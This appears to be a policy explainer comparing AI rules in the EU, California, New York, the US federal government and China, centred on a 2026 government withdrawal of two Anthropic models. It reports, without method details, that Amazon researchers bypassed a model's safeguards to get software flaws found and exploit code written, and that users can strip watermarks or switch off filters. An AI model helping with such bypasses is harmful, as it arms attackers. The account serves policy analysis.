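Marking rules are hardest to enforce when users run a model themselves. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, such as a complete video app, but the Commission says it does not cover a model released only as a component for others to build on. Whoever turns that model into an app has to add the marks. If someone runs the bare model at home and posts a clip in a personal capacity, no app provider has marked the clip and the user has no duty to label it. The clip can therefore reach the public without a mark or label, and no one has broken Article 50.

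A developer could build a watermark into the model before releasing it, as the Commission encourages, but a skilled user may be able to remove the watermark. From January 2027, California will bar websites that distribute generative AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures. This should make generators that don't add them harder to find on well-known sites, though it won't affect copies people already have.

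The EU's ban on intimate deepfake tools reaches further into open releases, because its application depends on what a system can foreseeably produce without significant technical modification. A developer would struggle to argue that a published generator's filter is adequate if anyone can switch it off in a minute. When people find a way around a better safeguard, the developer must correct the problem as far as its method of release reasonably allows. For an open-weight model, that may mean only publishing a safer version.

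Removal laws avoid much of this difficulty because the platform's duty is the same whichever model made the image. They also give victims a company to contact when the maker is anonymous. They are therefore the most dependable protection against images from open-weight models on large platforms, but they do not help a victim whose picture is circulating in a private chat or on a site that ignores the law.

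## How do governments respond when a frontier model jumps ahead?

Governments can set rules in advance for every powerful model, or step in when a particular model alarms them. The EU and California already have rules for developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. China requires companies to register a chatbot or video generator before the public can use it. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after launching them. Most of these measures target weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so they would have done little about a video model such as Seedance 2.0.

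### Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A common rule of thumb gives a rough count:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

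Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, that version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, almost four times the threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just below it.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission can hear about a model before it has been trained. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the list, based on factors such as how many people use it and what kinds of content it produces.

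Developers of these models have to test them, including by attacking them, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The safety report and when to update it

The act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. This code is separate from the one on marking AI content but has the same role. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

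Under the code, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model by the day of release. The report covers what the model can do, how the company tested it and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must always address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim one first. The Commission does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

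The Commission generally treats later versions built on the same large training run as one model, so a developer does not notify it again for each version. But the developer must update its safety report if something seriously weakens its argument that the model is safe. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or more computing power for each answer could all do this. If the developer makes such a change on purpose, it must finish the update before users get the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable model at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

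If Gemini Omni Flash is above the threshold, which Google has not confirmed, Google would probably have to reassess the risk of manipulation before switching on the speech editor it has withheld since May. This would apply even if Google did not retrain the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Large companies risk a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as under the marking rules, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay €600 million.

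### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York lawmakers passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version relies on publication and reporting, as SB 53 does.

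| | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Which companies | Any size | Main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Due at release | Safety report to the AI Office, under the code | Public report on the model and its risk tests | Similar to California |
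| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 makes a lab's safety framework partly enforceable. A large developer has to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. Anthropic can still rewrite its policy, as Mowshowitz objects, but the state's attorney general can now sue if the company ignores the version in force. The penalties are small for a company that earns billions, so the law depends mainly on publicity and on employee whistleblowers, whom it protects from retaliation.

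Neither state gives officials a general power to stop a release or recall a model. California's law also covers only a few kinds of incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. It probably wouldn't cover a report that someone had tricked a model into finding software flaws, the kind of report that led the US government to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### The June executive order

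In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the American arrangement a de facto licensing system. A licensing system normally has a published standard, an official who applies it and a penalty for proceeding without permission. The United States formally has no such system for AI models. The evidence for Conner's description is how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in the weeks after a new executive order.

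President Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

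Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore run before the partners get early access, not before the public launch. Short descriptions, such as the one in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), omit this detail. The government can also help choose the partners.

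The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that join may also face awkward questions about their training data and test results.

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a counterpart with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. On the evening of 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving access to either model to foreign nationals, even those who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The ban took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models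 for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company learned that officials had heard about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

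Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model in the test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not stop attackers from getting the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it used, so the government and Amazon could check the claim.

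Officials still had some reason to be cautious on the first day. Only Fable's safeguards keep its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. A bypass that looked narrow might have led to a broader one. That risk justified suspending Fable briefly while experts examined the report, but it was a weak reason to withdraw Mythos too, because Anthropic had already chosen to give its partners a version with fewer safeguards.

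Giving the government earlier access might not have prevented the dispute. American and British officials and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. They found no universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic had warned that users would find narrower ones. The government had no published standard for how serious a bypass had to be before it would act.

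### The legal basis for the withdrawal

The Commerce Department used export law. Harvard Law Review explains that the department's letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce can send such a notice to one company without first publishing a rule.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a section of the export regulations, deals mainly with foreign military intelligence. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, which is why the letter covered Anthropic's own staff.

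It is unclear whether these rules apply to a chatbot. A foreign user who sends Fable a question receives text, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce has advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not in itself an export. The department could argue that an answer containing attack code is controlled technology, but most answers contain no such code, and the letter restricted access to the whole model.

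The procedure is also open to question. The 2018 act describes a process for several departments to identify emerging technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no such review took place for Anthropic's models and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A company that disagrees has little chance to challenge this in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual judicial review of agency action. Anthropic complied but objected publicly.

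### What changed before the models returned

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricted both models, and Anthropic switched them off |
| 26 June | Commerce allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI gave a small group access to GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the restrictions |
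| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public |
| 8 July | News broke that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI began its own limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June Commerce finished reviewing its security concerns and lifted the remaining restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

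In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. After 19 days without the model, customers got back a version that was slightly harder to misuse but interrupted more harmless programming work.

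Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and will let officials test the safeguards too. It will report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power and staff for joint research. It agreed to work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this extended work that had been going on for almost two years, so the withdrawal may only have sped it up.

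The dispute also produced a proposal for judging bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

- how much the bypass adds to what people can already do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same thing. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it would need its own testers to do the scoring, because a developer has an incentive to rate a bypass of its own model as minor.

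### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the model to officials beforehand and, at their request, limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under government pressure and the partners as vetted by federal officials.

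The government cleared a broad launch 12 days later without publicly explaining what it had looked for or found. No law forced OpenAI to wait, but the request came two weeks after the Anthropic letter, and a company planning a launch that summer could easily imagine receiving a similar letter.

### Is it licensing?

Conner makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he is a vice president. He accepts that withdrawing the Anthropic models may have been legitimate and that another president might have done it, but he objects to secrecy and unchecked power. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and Conner warns that they could secretly favour one company over another or choose a political party as a "trusted partner".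 The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so outsiders have trouble telling a security decision from a political one.

The Trump administration describes its policy as voluntary cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the country ahead in AI. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. This limit applies only to that section, however, and Commerce relied on export law instead.

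Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to create a permit system without a basis in law. Export controls gave the government an arguable legal basis, at least for a single model. They do not create a general duty to ask permission, which is the best argument against calling the system licensing. Nobody has published evidence that the government formally refused a licence to OpenAI or Anthropic. But a developer that ignores an informal request risks losing its product for weeks, so the system may differ little from licensing in practice.

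"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. The term is harder to apply to later releases, because outsiders do not know which of the autumn's models officials reviewed under the framework. Conner wrote in October that the public still could not tell which models the framework covers or who has seen it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

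Critics also disagree about the remedy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal "the worst version" of licensing because it came after the launch and followed no agreed threshold, which is an argument for a clearer licence. Stratfor's warning that restricting American models could help Chinese rivals supports having fewer restrictions. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models if Congress writes it into law and the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

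The framework also leaves out open models, which is another large gap, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Because it is voluntary, it works only with companies that want to cooperate. One lobbyist told Axios it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. It describes four layers of oversight, with internal and outside audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

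The voluntary superintelligence accord creates no legally binding rules for now (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The agreement may still have some effect. A company that has publicly promised outside audits will have to explain itself if it stops them, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. But the agreement covers the companies' general oversight of their models and does not give the government a way to decide whether the next model is ready for release.

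### Amodei's five principles

In the November essay that announced Anthropic's voluntary delay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and submit to audits.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each lab, with access similar to an employee's.
4. Speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
5. Government and industry control the overall pace of frontier development.

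Existing laws contain parts of the first two. The EU requires risk assessment and testing, and California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much they used outside evaluators. No law in the EU, California or New York requires the other three. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, but because these are only recommendations, each company can decide how much the evaluators see.

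Lawmakers will find the last two principles hardest to put into practice. To enforce a speed limit, a regulator would have to know when a lab finished training a model and what its staff then used it for. Controlling the whole industry's pace also requires some agreement with China. Amodei wants one, along with continued limits on chip exports. The White House took a much smaller step in September, when it announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

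Lotz reported that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Politicians in Washington are arguing over whether to override state laws. Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome because Anthropic already does some of what he proposes, so a law would impose new costs on its rivals and require fewer changes from Anthropic. This does not make his principles wrong, but legislators should ask smaller developers how much it would cost to comply.

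| Measure | Who has to follow it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Their developers | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Large developers | Fines |
| June executive order | Federal agencies; developers volunteer | Nothing under the order itself |
| Commerce Department letter | Anthropic, until 30 June | Penalties under export law |
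| White House Accord | Signatories, voluntarily | Criticism, and possibly a claim of deception |
| Amodei's principles | Nobody; Anthropic applies some by choice | Nothing |

### Registration in China

China's system comes closest to a formal licence. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, they wait for registration before launching. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The rules do not cover models that companies use only internally or offer only abroad.

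A national standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, from undermining the state to infringing copyright or misusing someone's likeness. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden requests. It may refuse no more than 5% of those on a list of legitimate requests, which discourages companies from passing the test with a model that refuses almost everything.

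Chinese developers know much more about what their regulator will test than American developers knew in June 2026. But much of the standard protects the state from criticism, so a government that copied the whole procedure would also copy its censorship. The tests mainly measure what a model will say, so they are a poor way to discover whether it can break into a hospital's network or help train its successor.

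### Which triggers would have caught Seedance 2.0?

The great advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can calculate whether a model will cross it before the model exists. It also leaves little room for favouritism. But it doesn't directly measure what a model can do, and a lab can make a large advance with better methods without using more computing power. A threshold that singled out a few models in 2023 will also cover many more as training runs grow. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and California plans to review its definitions every year.

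ByteDance has not published how much computing power it used to train Seedance 2.0. Meta's 2024 video generator, Movie Gen, had 30 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb above, a model of that size would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to cross the EU threshold, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 used. It would need about 560 trillion to reach the American states' threshold. Seedance 2.0 may be much larger than Movie Gen, so it could exceed the EU threshold, but it is unlikely to exceed the American one.

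The developer of a video generator can have legal duties in Europe even if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a text-to-video model trained with more than 10^23 operations as a general-purpose model. Its developer must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Those documents would have been more useful to Hollywood than a report on biological weapons. But ByteDance first launched Seedance only in China, so it had no duties under the European rules when the fake Tom Cruise video appeared.

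Testing what a model can do gives better evidence of danger, as long as officials test for the right ability. The American test covers cyberattacks, and a video generator would score close to zero on it. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition leaves out copied film characters, and so do the labs' own thresholds. The EU code's category of harmful manipulation fits deepfakes better, but a developer has to assess a model for it only if the model already counts as a systemic risk.

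China's assessment covers likeness and copyright, but that did not stop users in China from making clips of film stars within days of Seedance's launch. ByteDance may have offered the new model under an earlier registration. Or the model may have passed the assessment, since a company can fail up to 100 of 1,000 questions and still meet the 90% standard.

| Trigger | Claude Fable 5 | Seedance 2.0 |
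|---|---|---|
| EU, more than 10^25 operations | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| California and New York, more than 10^26 operations | Probably | Unlikely |
| American test of cyber abilities | Probably | No |
| Chinese registration | Only if Anthropic offered it to the public in China | Yes, but it did not prevent the copying |
| Official discretion | Yes, three days after launch | A request from Japan within two weeks |

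Officials with discretion can respond to a danger that no rule covers, as Japan's government did when it asked ByteDance for changes. But discretion is useful only if the official has some power over the developer. Commerce could restrict Anthropic because the company exports from the United States, whereas export controls do not apply in the same way to a Chinese model running in China. The Commission could add Seedance to its list of systemic-risk models because of its users and the content it produces, but only once ByteDance offered it in Europe.

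The three triggers work best at different times. A government can use computing power to decide which training runs to ask about, then use ability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. It should use discretion only as a last resort for surprises, with a short time limit and a right of appeal, so that a mistake like the withdrawal of Mythos 5 from its vetted users does not last two weeks.

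For video, a product's features would be a more useful trigger than any of these. A government could require tests before a company launches a product that accepts photographs of real people or changes what someone says in a video. That rule would have covered Seedance 2.0, Grok's image editor and Omni's missing speech editor, regardless of how much computing power went into each. The EU's new ban on tools that make intimate deepfakes already works similarly.
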